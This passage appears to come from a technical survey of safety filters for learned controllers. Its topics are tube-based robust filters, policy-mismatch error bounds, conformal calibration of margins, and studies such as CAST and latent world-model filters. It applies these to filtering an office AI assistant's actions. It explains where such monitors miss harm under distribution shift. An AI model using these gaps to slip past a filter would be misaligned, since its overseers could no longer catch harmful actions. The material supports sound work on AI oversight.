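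Most of these filters fix the feedback K before the system runs, which can make the tube wider than necessary. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, instead optimise the feedback together with the backup plan at every step. Their filter certified more states as safe and changed the proposed commands less often, but it needed more computation and works only for linear systems.

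### The robust predictive safety filter

For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger extended their predictive filter, which keeps a stored backup plan, to a model with errors. Let u be the proposed action, v₀ to v_{N−1} the planned commands and μ₀ to μ_N the states that the model predicts. At each step the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − v₀‖, subject to

- μ₀ = the current state, and μᵢ₊₁ = f(μᵢ, vᵢ)
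- μᵢ in Xᵢ and vᵢ in Uᵢ
- E(μᵢ, vᵢ) inside Eᵢ
- μ_N in T_N

The sets Xᵢ, Uᵢ and T_N are tightened versions of the acceptable states, the allowed commands and the terminal set. The set E(μᵢ, vᵢ) contains the model errors that are plausible at that point given the data so far. Keeping this set inside Eᵢ stops the plan from relying on regions where the model is poor. If the proposed action can start a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged.

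To tighten the constraints, one first scales each limit to 1, so that "angle at most 185 degrees" becomes angle/185° ≤ 1. At step i of the plan, the limit is 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε · (1 + √ρ + … + (√ρ)ⁱ⁻¹) = ε · (1 − (√ρ)ⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

The number ε is the tightening one step ahead, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes the contraction. This is the corridor formula with √ρ in place of 0.9.

As with a perfect model, the guarantee needs a safe terminal set. The set of plausible model errors must also contain the true error at all times with probability at least p, and it must not change abruptly from one state to the next. The contraction assumption requires a tracking policy that can steer any state x towards a nearby planned state z, with corrections no larger than a fixed multiple of the gap. It also requires a function V(x, z) that behaves like a squared distance,

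c₁‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c₂‖x − z‖²,

and that shrinks to at most ρ · V(x, z) after each step of tracking. The distance itself then shrinks by a factor of √ρ. The filter never has to compute the tracking policy, because the proof needs only its existence.

By Theorem 4.6, for every ε above zero there is an error size ê above zero such that the system stays within all its limits forever with probability at least p, if the filter accepts only plans whose plausible errors are at most ê and finds such a plan at the start.

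The shape of the tightening rule follows from the proof. Suppose the filter applies the first command of a plan and the real state lands a distance ê from the prediction. The tracking policy could steer back towards the old plan, and after i more steps the gap would be at most √(c₂/c₁) · (√ρ)ⁱ · ê. At that step the old plan satisfies the limit 1 − εᵢ₊₁. The new plan starts one step later, so it only has to satisfy the looser limit 1 − εᵢ. The difference between the two limits is (√ρ)ⁱ · ε, which shrinks at the same rate as the gap. If ê is small enough compared with ε, the corrected plan therefore stays within the looser limit at every step, and the rest of the proof is the same as for a perfect model.

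### The pendulum experiment

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum had to swing up from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) while staying between −60 and 185 degrees. The model started with only a little data from around the hanging position. A crude learning policy applied full torque in one direction and then the other, searching at random for the best moment to switch. Each attempt lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the model learned from the data after every attempt.

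The filter planned 20 steps ahead with ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02. Since √0.99 is about 0.995, tracking errors shrink by only 0.5 percent per step, and the tightening at step 20 is

0.02 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − √0.99) = 0.38.

The backup plan therefore has to end in a terminal set that is 38 percent smaller in each direction, which allows angles up to 18.6 degrees from hanging instead of 30. The 185-degree limit falls to 181 degrees one step ahead and to 118 degrees at step 19.

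The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of simulated time, without having broken a limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

The experiment supports the design, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ρ and ε by running simulations until the constraints held, rather than deriving them from the pendulum's equations. The proof's condition for the terminal set would allow a model error of at most 0.0105 (with angles in radians), even in the best case of c₁ = c₂, but the experiment allowed 0.02. The plausible errors also extended only one standard deviation in each direction, and a normally distributed error would fall outside that range about a third of the time.

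### When the margin leaves no room

Contraction has a large effect on the margin, especially over long horizons. The table keeps ε at 0.02 and changes only ρ:

| ρ | Error shrinks per step by | Tightening at step 20 | Tightening at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 38% | 158% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 17% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7% | 7% |

A tightening above 100 percent leaves no acceptable state. With the pendulum's settings this happens at step 58, so a filter that planned 60 steps ahead could never find a first plan. A longer horizon normally helps because it gives the backup plan more time to reach the terminal set, but with weak contraction the margin eventually covers the whole safe region.

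A filter can also fail to find a safe command during operation. The proof guarantees a next plan only while model errors stay within the assumed bound. One strong gust of wind can exceed that bound and push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints, leaving the optimisation problem without a solution.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery step for this case. The filter first calculates the smallest total amount by which a plan would have to break the constraints. It then relaxes them by that amount and looks for the command closest to the proposed one. With relaxation alone, the filter can always find a command, but the system might never return to safety. The method therefore also tightens the constraints slightly along the plan and adds a penalty on the final state. Under its assumptions, the total violation then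 falls until the original filter works again. This recovery step is useful when a violation can be reversed, as when a car is half a metre over a lane marking, but it would do little for an assistant that has already published a payroll file.

### Treating policy mismatch as a disturbance

So far the disturbance has come from the environment. A difference between two policies can enter the same calculation. Suppose that in every state the deployed policy's action differs from the surrogate's by at most d, and that changing an action by some amount changes the next state by at most L times that amount. If the surrogate would choose u and the deployed policy chooses u + δ, then

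‖f(x, u + δ) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ ≤ L · d.

The policy mismatch therefore adds an error of at most L · d per step. If the corridor robot moves half a metre per step, changing its heading by one radian shifts it sideways by at most half a metre, so L is 0.5. If the surrogate's headings are within 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) of the deployed policy's, the mismatch adds at most 1 cm per step, the same as the slipping wheels.

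Control engineers use this conversion when they replace a slow predictive controller with a fast neural network that imitates it. The network is the deployed policy, but the safety guarantee comes from the slow controller's plans. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) choose how far the two may differ, convert that difference to a disturbance and tighten the slow controller's constraints to match. Their tightening assumes that nothing corrects an error during the prediction. With a growth factor of 1.1, the last of 20 constraints would have to be tightened by 57 times the per-step error, as in the corridor. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that in extreme cases this growth can leave the controller without a feasible plan.

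*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier version of the idea, which assumes contraction and uses the same tightening rule as the pendulum filter. Hertneck and colleagues say that a method without contraction typically allows an error too small for a network to achieve.

Someone also has to show that the difference is at most d. Alsmeier and colleagues do this from the training data. If neither controller's command changes faster than a known rate as the state changes, a small difference at the training states implies a small difference at all states near them. But the training states have to cover the whole state space, and in a four-dimensional system, like the chemical reactor they simulated, halving the spacing takes about 16 times as many states. Hertneck and colleagues instead run the network from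 random starting states and count the runs in which it stays within the limit throughout. By their formula, even if every run passes, it takes 26,492 runs to conclude with 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of runs would pass.

### Who corrects the error?

The conversion gives the error added at each step. Whether the errors level off depends on what pulls the true path back towards the predicted one. In tube control, the filter's own feedback does this. The designer chooses that feedback and can calculate how strongly it shrinks the error.

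A policy-prediction filter only watches. Let F(x) be the next state under the deployed policy and F̂(x) the next state under the surrogate, in the same environment. If x is the real state and x̂ the predicted one, the gap after the next step is

F(x) − F̂(x̂) = [F(x) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F̂(x̂)].

The first bracket compares two runs of the deployed policy that start from slightly different states. The second is the policy mismatch, which is at most L · d. If the deployed policy shrinks differences between states by a factor g below 1, the forecast error never exceeds L · d / (1 − g). If it lets them grow, the error grows too. In the corridor, a deployed policy that always steers back to the middle keeps the forecast error below 10 cm. A policy that lets the robot drift can produce an error of 57 cm after 20 steps, even though its output stays within about 1 degree of the surrogate's at every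 moment.

One can split the gap the other way and rely on the surrogate's contraction, which may be easier to check. The limit d must then hold in the states the deployed policy reaches, and a developer who has compared the two policies only in surrogate rollouts doesn't know whether it does.

Many sensible policies do not contract. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor, and the policy passes it on whichever side is nearer. Two robots that start 1 cm apart can then end up on opposite sides. A tube controller avoids this by choosing one side and holding the robot to it. A filter that only predicts the policy has to allow for both sides, so its tube must be wide enough to contain the pillar.

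### Planning with a simpler model

The surrogate can also be a simplified model of the machine itself. Planning a route for a drone with ten state variables takes too long for real-time use, so planners often treat the drone as a point that can move in any direction. The real drone cannot follow the planned path exactly, so engineers commonly enlarge the obstacles by an amount that seems sufficient.

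*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) calculates this amount using a pursuit game in which the detailed model chases the simple one. One player chooses the simple model's motion and the wind to make the gap between the models as large as possible, and the other controls the detailed model to keep the gap small. Solving the game gives the largest gap that can occur, called the tracking-error bound, and a controller that enforces it. The drone may use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but at the edge it must use the one from the game. The planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound.

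The bound assumes that the planner tries to escape from the drone following it, which real planners don't do. This makes the bound larger than necessary, but it then holds for any planner that uses the same simple model, and the calculation needs no map of the obstacles. For a simulated car with five state variables following a model with three, the bound was 0.065, about two thirds of the distance the simple car covers in a second, and the actual error stayed below 0.05. For the drone with ten state variables, in wind, the bound was about 0.9, the distance the point model covers in 1.8 seconds along one axis at full speed.

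The calculation for the car took 23 hours, and this method can handle only about five variables. The calculation for the drone was feasible only because the drone's equations split into three smaller systems. In a third example, the drone could not keep up with its planning model indefinitely, so the bound grew with time and was valid only up to a fixed horizon.

Barrier functions offer a similar margin for systems with a slow and a fast part. A barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and the controller limits how quickly it may fall. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, use a simplified model in which the fast part, such as the current in a robot's motors, settles instantly. They require

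dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + η,

where α(h) is the usual limit, which falls to zero at the edge, and η is an extra margin for the neglected part. They prove that the real system stays safe from a known set of starting states if the fast part is stable and fast enough. In simulations of a two-jointed arm with η = 0.1, they slowed the motor currents in ten stages. With fast currents the arm stayed safe, but with slow ones it broke its constraints, even though the controller was designed to keep the margin in the simplified model. The fast part can also be the filter's own optimiser, so a filter that acts on half-finished calculations needs this kind of margin too.

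All these methods require the real system to follow the simple one. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) states this as a formal assumption about the full system's ability to track commands from the reduced model. When the controller can push hard enough, the simple model can be very poor. Lanza, Dennstädt and colleagues (2025), in *Safe continual learning in model predictive control with prescribed bounds on the tracking error*, let the designer choose the width ψ of the tube in advance. A feedback controller then corrects the gap e between the real and the predicted output with a command of size

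ψ · |e| / (ψ² − e²).

With ψ = 1, the command is 0.67 at a gap of 0.5, 4.7 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. This growth keeps the gap below 1 for a certain class of systems, even if planning starts with almost no model. But with a poor model, the commands can become very large and change rapidly, and a real motor may be unable to deliver them.

### What a tube for text would need

Nothing steers the office assistant back when it departs from the small model's prediction, so a tube would require the assistant's own behaviour to be contracting, so that earlier departures shrink over time. It would also require a useful measure of distance between states and a limit on the error added at each step.

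Counting changed words does not give a useful distance, because "create the public link" and "revoke the public link" differ by one word and have opposite effects. Total variation distance is more suitable because it bounds the difference in the probability of harm, but when measured over whole texts, it can't contract as they get longer. The first 200 tokens of a session include the first 100, so anything that distinguishes two models' texts at token 100 still distinguishes them at token 200.

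Contraction is possible only if the state omits some information about the session. Suppose the designer tracks only the sharing settings of the company's folders, and a script regularly resets them. Two sessions that had diverged can then return to the same settings. If the next settings from any two starting points coincide with probability at least β, the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − β per step, and an error of d per step adds up to at most d/β. With d = 0.01 and β = 0.2, this bound is 0.05, however long the session. Without contraction, the bound would reach 0.2 after 20 steps.

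Even this would help less than a tube helps a robot. The assistant's next command also depends on the text the designer left out, so the calculation may not apply. And the 0.05 limit applies to the settings at one moment, whereas a leak can occur if a folder is public even once during the session.

The limit on each step's error is also a problem, because robust control assumes that errors may occur at every step but are always small. Two language models with nearly the same probabilities usually choose the same token, but when they choose different ones, the difference can be as large as that between "create" and "revoke". Meng measured an acceptance rate of 0.922 for two related models. If every token had this rate, two runs coupled to agree as often as possible would stay identical for 100 tokens only about 3 times in 10,000.

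Hidden states and other latent representations are lists of numbers, so a designer can measure the distance between them. That distance is useful for safety only if nearby points carry similar risk, which the designer would have to test. Using a latent model does not guarantee contraction. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield for Atari games predicts in a latent space, but its theorem adds up the errors from each step. The contraction has to be a property of the real agent and its environment, so training a latent model to contract would not solve the problem. A model that mapped every state to the same point would contract perfectly but would be useless for prediction.

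A designer can test whether the deployed assistant corrects errors introduced by the surrogate. The test takes a recorded session, replaces one of the assistant's commands with the surrogate's, and lets the assistant continue from both versions in a sandbox. If the folders, permissions and rate of harm become more alike as the sessions continue, the assistant tends to correct such errors. If they diverge, a margin measured over three steps will be too small for thirty. Errors built up in Gu and colleagues' low-precision copies, which is some reason to expect divergence.

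The filter could also supply the correction, as a tube controller does. It could require the assistant to submit its next few commands as a list, check the whole list and then block any command that isn't on it. This would remove the policy error while the list lasts, leaving only errors about the current state and the file system's replies, and errors in the judge. The assistant would have to submit a new list whenever a reply made a different command necessary, so the method would suit routine work, such as moving a known set of files, much better than open-ended research.

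## Calibrating a margin from recorded errors

A tube requires a limit on the error at every step, and for most learned policies nobody can derive one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead sets the margin from recorded errors, without a model of how they arise. It guarantees only a limit on how often errors exceed the margin, and only as long as new episodes resemble the recorded ones.

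### The procedure

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where pedestrians will walk. Its designer records 99 episodes and scores each by the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and real positions at any moment. If at most 5 percent of future episodes may have scores above the margin, the designer sets it to the 95th smallest recorded score.

The next episode brings the number of scores to 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 5 percent chance of being among the five largest, and only then can it exceed the 95th smallest recorded score. With n episodes and a permitted miss rate of ε, the margin is the k-th smallest score, where

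k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For ε = 5 percent, this takes at least 19 episodes. With fewer, k is larger than n and no finite margin is valid.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded episodes and the new one is equally likely. Independent episodes with the same robot, policy and streets meet this condition, whatever the distribution of their errors.

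Errors at individual steps usually aren't independent, because a forecaster that mispredicts a pedestrian at one step will probably do so at the next. A margin that covers the error at 99 percent of steps can also be exceeded at least once in most episodes. Calibrating on the largest error in each episode avoids both problems.

The 5 percent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the designer might have recorded. For any one set, the true miss rate typically differs from it by about 2 percentage points. A designer who wants 95 percent confidence that the miss rate from a single set is at most 5 percent can use the largest of 59 scores as the margin. That margin is too small only if all 59 episodes fell outside the worst 5 percent, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent.

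### CAST: certify first, then select

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) applies this calibration to robots with diffusion policies, which turn random noise into short sequences of commands called chunks. The policy stays frozen when a new constraint appears, such as an obstacle crossing the workspace. At each decision, the paper's method, CAST, samples eight chunks and keeps those that pass a safety certificate. It then executes the one that a learned critic rates most likely to complete the task. If no chunk passes, CAST falls back on an edited chunk or a braking manoeuvre.

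Let h(p, ξ) be the clearance between a robot at position p and a hazard at position ξ. A chunk passes if, at every step j,

h(p̂ⱼ, ξ̂ⱼ) − δ − qⱼ − rⱼ ≥ 0.

The hats mark predictions. The margin δ covers errors in the robot's predicted position, qⱼ covers errors in the hazard's, and rⱼ keeps the clearance from shrinking too quickly. With δ = 2 cm, qⱼ = 5 cm and rⱼ = 0, the predicted clearance must be at least 7 cm.

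A 2 cm error in the predicted position of either the robot or the hazard reduces the clearance by at most 2 cm. This gives the first part of Theorem 1, that every step of a certified chunk is safe while both errors stay within their margins, however bad the critic is. There is no policy error within a chunk because the robot executes exactly the commands that CAST checked.

The second part bounds the risk over a whole episode. Moroncelli and Roveda score each recorded episode by the hazard forecast's largest error, after dividing each error by a scale that can allow for larger errors further ahead. The conformal margin then gives

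P(any violation) ≤ ε + P(B).

Here ε is the chance that the hazard leaves its margin, and B is the event that, at some step, the robot's own prediction error exceeds the predicted clearance minus qⱼ. For a certified chunk, B can occur only if that error is larger than δ.

The same calibration works for every controller because the theorem assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the obstacle. The obstacle's path, the sensor's measurements of it and the forecast are then the same whatever the robot does, so the scores have the same distribution under any policy. A pedestrian who steps aside for the robot would violate this assumption.

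The robot's own error has no such protection, because it depends on which movements the policy chooses. The calibration therefore does not determine P(B). In one task, Moroncelli and Roveda set δ to the 95th percentile of the predictor's error, so about one error in twenty was larger.

They checked the theorem on a simulated arm that delivers a can past a slow obstacle. The comparison was with an output filter, which changes the policy's action as little as the certificate requires. Success means that the robot finishes the task and keeps the constraint throughout. Each figure comes from 200 episodes:

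| Calibration | Relative margin | Forecast left its margin (CAST / filter) | Success (CAST / filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 1.00 | 56.5% / 62.5% | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| 50% of episodes | 1.07 | 40.0% / 41.5% | 0.69 / 0.43 |
| 20% of episodes | 1.17 | 16.5% / 18.5% | 0.67 / 0.39 |
| 5% of episodes | 1.30 | 4.5% / 5.5% | 0.64 / 0.38 |

The per-step margins failed in more than half of the episodes. Widening them by 30 percent lowered the miss rate to about 5 percent but moderately reduced success. The two controllers had similar miss rates, as the theorem predicts.

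There were almost no collisions at any setting, because a forecast error matters only when the robot is close to the obstacle. The bound is much more pessimistic. In the 5 percent row, B occurred in 12 percent of CAST's episodes, so the bound's two parts add up to about 17 percent. Wider hazard margins also made B more frequent, since they leave less clearance to absorb the robot's own error.

In the main can-delivery tests, with five constraints, the output filter succeeded in 37 to 61 percent of episodes. CAST succeeded in 70 to 89 percent and broke a constraint in at most 0.5 percent. Most of the gain came from the critic, which picked better chunks, not from the certificate.

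The guarantee doesn't cover fallback chunks that fail the certificate. In a task with a learned predictor of the arm's movement, CAST had violations only in episodes that contained such a chunk, and none in the 554 episodes with only certified chunks. When the obstacle in the can task was twice as wide, CAST often had no certified chunk to execute, and violations rose to 32 percent.

### Simulating the policy's later choices

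A certified chunk can lead to a dead end. In another test, a simulated wheeled robot (a unicycle model) had learned two routes around an obstacle, and a forbidden zone blocked one of them. Once the robot had started down the blocked route, the only certified chunks were ones that made it brake. CAST succeeded in 81 percent of episodes and stalled in 15 percent.

The CAST-V variant predicts whether the frozen policy will still have safe options later. It simulates four continuations of each candidate it considers. In each continuation, the policy draws four new chunks at each of the next eight decisions. A continuation is viable if at least one chunk is certified at every decision or if the robot reaches the goal. Among the candidates with at least two viable continuations, CAST-V executes the one the critic scores highest. It succeeded in 99 percent of episodes and stalled in 0.4 percent.

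This is policy prediction with the deployed policy's own samples. The simulation still differs slightly from deployment, because the simulated controller takes the first certified chunk while the real one uses a critic. The error is cautious in one respect, since the best possible rule for choosing among the same number of samples would keep certified chunks available at least as often as taking the first one does.

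The lookahead has to be long enough to reveal the dead end. With a lookahead of one, two or four decisions, success stayed between 80 and 83 percent. The full lookahead raised the time per decision from 1.7 to 18.4 milliseconds and can also make the robot too cautious. When the arm had to deliver a can around a pillar, CAST-V succeeded in 77 percent of episodes and plain CAST in 88 percent.

A third version learns viability from logs and runs no simulations. It reached 95 percent on the unicycle and 98 percent on a simulated quadrotor, where CAST-V reached 93 percent. Moroncelli and Roveda also made the unicycle's actuators 30 percent weaker than in the certificate's model. For the worst policy, violations rose to 38 percent of episodes with CAST, 6.4 percent with CAST-V and 1.6 percent with the learned version. Avoiding dead ends helped but didn't restore the guarantee, because the certificate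 still relied on the wrong model.

Ranking errors affect whether the robot finishes the task. Suppose the critic's scores for certified chunks are accurate to within e, except for a share η that it may misjudge badly. The success probability lost by following the critic is then at most

2e + g + 1 − (1 − η)ᴺ,

where N is the number of samples and g is an allowance for a critic trained on the wrong goal. With η = 1 percent, the final terms add 8 percentage points for 8 samples and 28 for 32, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a chunk the critic badly overrates. A wrong goal can be just as harmful. If the critic doesn't know about the forbidden zone and prefers the blocked route, one of eight samples will nearly always offer it that route. On the unicycle, raising the number of samples to 1,024 cut CAST's success from 81 to 14 percent.

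### Calibrating a threshold

The same ranking argument can set the threshold of a filter that outputs a risk score. The designer of the payroll filter could collect 99 harmful actions from different sessions and record the risk the filter predicted for each. If the filter is allowed to miss 5 percent of harmful actions, the threshold is the fifth-smallest recorded risk, and the filter blocks every action that scores at or above it. Value-filtered decoding also calibrates its threshold from data.

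Calibrating the threshold on recorded harmful actions compensates for the surrogate's mismatch with the deployed policy without measuring it. If the surrogate underestimates the risk, the harmful actions get low scores, so the threshold falls and the filter raises more false alarms. If the surrogate predicts zero risk for five of the 99 harmful actions, the threshold is zero and the filter blocks every action.

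Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much the information used to compute the score matters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their filters use the latent state of a world model, a learned model that compresses camera images and predicts what follows an action. In a simulated maze, a planner steers a ball past a block that is visible only in the images, and the fallback is to brake. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to miss 2 percent of harmful actions.

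| Source of the latent state | All harmful actions missed | Block collisions missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters came within sampling error of the 2 percent target, yet the first could not detect the block. When Mootz and colleagues moved only the block, that filter's score hardly changed. It met the target by being strict about collisions with walls, which are more common. A filter calibrated to an average target can therefore still miss one kind of harm. If one kind matters most, the designer has to calibrate on it separately.

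In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) instead calibrate a threshold for unfamiliarity. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat disagreement above that threshold as a failure to avoid. Their filter, UNISafe, learns a fallback that steers away from both known failures and unfamiliar situations. In a simulated task in which a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41 percent without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe.

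The calibration data contain only familiar episodes, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can also be wrong in a situation the networks treat as familiar.

### When the policy changes

A new policy produces different episodes, and the old ones are then no longer exchangeable with the next. Let D be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of whole episodes. The probability of exceeding the margin can then rise by at most D:

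new miss rate ≤ ε + D.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) starts from this bound and notes that D is impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions' probabilities.

For long episodes, the bound is often uninformative. If the two policies differ by 0.002 at each step, D can reach 0.63 after 500 steps, and a 5 percent miss rate could become 68 percent. Harmless differences in wording also count towards D.

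Only changes in the score matter for the margin. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. For the scores, this distance is often much smaller than the total variation. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound gives no useful guarantee, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90 percent coverage. But estimating this distance requires episodes from the new policy, and a developer who has enough of those can use them to recalibrate instead.

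Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecast that ignored this reaction. When they calibrated the margin on a pedestrian who didn't react to the car, the reacting pedestrian stayed inside it in almost none of the episodes, instead of the intended 90 percent. Recalibrating after each change to the car's plan didn't help at first, because each new margin fitted the previous plan.

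Switching on a filter can have the same effect. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that the calibration data may not include the filter's recovery actions. Mootz and colleagues' calibration covers random actions, and they leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work.

### Reweighting the old episodes

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to recorded cases that are more likely under the new distribution. For a policy change, an episode's weight w is the same product of probability ratios as in importance sampling, here of the new policy to the old. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both. The margin is the smallest m for which

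(sum of wᵢ over episodes with score at most m) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new) ≥ 1 − ε.

A language model supplies the probabilities, but three difficulties remain. *KMM-CP* (2026) requires the old distribution to cover everything the new one can produce.

Uneven weights also make the resulting miss rate less reliable because they shrink the effective sample, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one rare region and 0.99 everywhere else. In any bound that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set then counts as about 21 times smaller.

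The third difficulty applies only to scoring whole episodes. The new episode's weight, w_new, is unknown until the episode ends, so the designer needs an upper limit on it. If the weights of the 99 recorded episodes add up to 99 and ε is 5 percent, no finite margin exists once w_new can exceed 5.2. With a ratio of up to 1.05 per step, w_new can exceed 5.2 after 34 steps.

A related method gives old data less weight without estimating any ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances, so the loss is small if the data that differ most from the new case have little weight. The designer chooses the weights in advance, for instance by favouring recent sessions, and must judge how much each session differs from the new case.

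### Margins for a range of distributions

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that stay valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the idea to safe planning and gives the formula for shifts measured in total variation distance. If the distribution of scores may shift by up to ρ, the permitted miss rate drops from ε to ε − ρ, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

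With 99 episodes, ε = 5 percent and ρ = 0.04, the designer calibrates at 1 percent and uses the largest recorded score. A larger ρ requires more episodes, and at 0.05 or above no number of episodes is enough. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) suggests that the method can also cover the gap between a simulator and the real system. But someone has to justify the value of ρ, and the guarantee fails if the real shift is larger than ρ.

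Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the allowance from the size of the policy change. Let q be the margin calibrated under the current policy, and let β be the most that another agent's path can move per unit of change in the robot's commands. The next margin is then

r_next = q + β · (largest change in any command).

The new commands in turn depend on the margin, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound this effect with a single number κ, the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the margin. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the current margin r, the solution is

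r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with six quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the starting margin was 8 metres and q was about 1.31 metres. The first update reduced the margin to (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above the intended 90 percent throughout.

This method needs no overlap between the two policies' actions, so it can handle changes that make likelihood ratios infinite. But it requires small changes in commands to have limited effects, which is plausible for a quadcopter but not for an office assistant's text commands.

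### Adjusting the margin during operation

A filter that soon learns how wrong each prediction was can correct its margin as it runs. Adaptive conformal inference keeps an adjustable miss rate αₜ and updates it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so αₜ settles only if there are about four successes for every miss.

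The average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

however the errors arise, even if the policy changes every day. With these settings, that is 17/T. After 100 steps the miss rate could still be 37 percent, and after 1,000 it could be 21.7 percent. All the misses could also fall at the most dangerous moments.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to decide when a learned fallback should take over. Its method, ACoFi, compares the learned safety value of an action with an updated estimate one step later. Both come from the same learned function, so they can match while both are wrong. The paper calls the result a soft guarantee because it limits only the long-run rate of such errors.

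Cao and Bansal exposed this weakness by sending a simulated car into a slippery zone, absent from the training data, where it traveled 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps, the predictions of UNISafe's networks continued to agree with one another, and both filters let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. This distance rose sharply in the slippery zone. The adaptive rule uses recent distances to set a radius, and the filter judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted state. The car steered away in time. Searching for the lowest value roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step in their hardware tests.

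Cao and Bansal replayed recorded failures with delayed camera images on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin. Their filter prevented twice as many of these failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter, but UNISafe often stalled before finishing.

Cao and Bansal limit the radius with a second calibration on whole episodes, so that the search doesn't reach meaningless latent states. The resulting theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the radius. In their simulated arm task, the bound is 30 percent of steps plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps in an episode, and it holds in at least 95 percent of episodes. For a 100-step episode, the bound is 47 percent. The theorem covers prediction errors, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety.

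Adjusting the margin online is only workable if the system can survive the errors used to adjust it. A car that slides further than predicted may still have room to brake, but an error in the payroll filter's forecast may be discovered only after the file is public. A developer who replaces the assistant's model therefore needs fresh sandbox sessions with the new model before release, or a way to calibrate that model against an old policy known to be safe.

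## Choosing among candidate actions with an imperfect prediction

A margin determines whether one proposed action may go ahead. Many policies sample their actions at random, so a filter can also draw several candidates and execute the one with the lowest predicted risk. This is harder than giving a warning, because the model has to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones in the same situation, not just recognise that the situation is dangerous. A model that recognises dangerous situations well can still be little better than chance at telling which actions are safe.

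### Detecting danger and ranking actions

Researchers usually judge a risk predictor by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Duan's probe tests. Here, if every harmful action is paired with every safe one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful action has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose a robot arm has ten candidate movements at a crowded table and ten at a nearly empty one. Nine of the movements at the crowded table would knock something over, and one at the nearly empty table would. A predictor that uses only information about the table assigns the same high risk to every movement at the crowded table and the same low risk to every movement at the other. Of the 100 pairs of one harmful and one safe movement, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and 18 are ties, so its AUROC is 0.90. But it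 doesn't distinguish safe movements from harmful ones at the same table, so its AUROC within each table is 0.5. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use the same numbers to show how a language model's confidence can identify easy questions without identifying correct answers.

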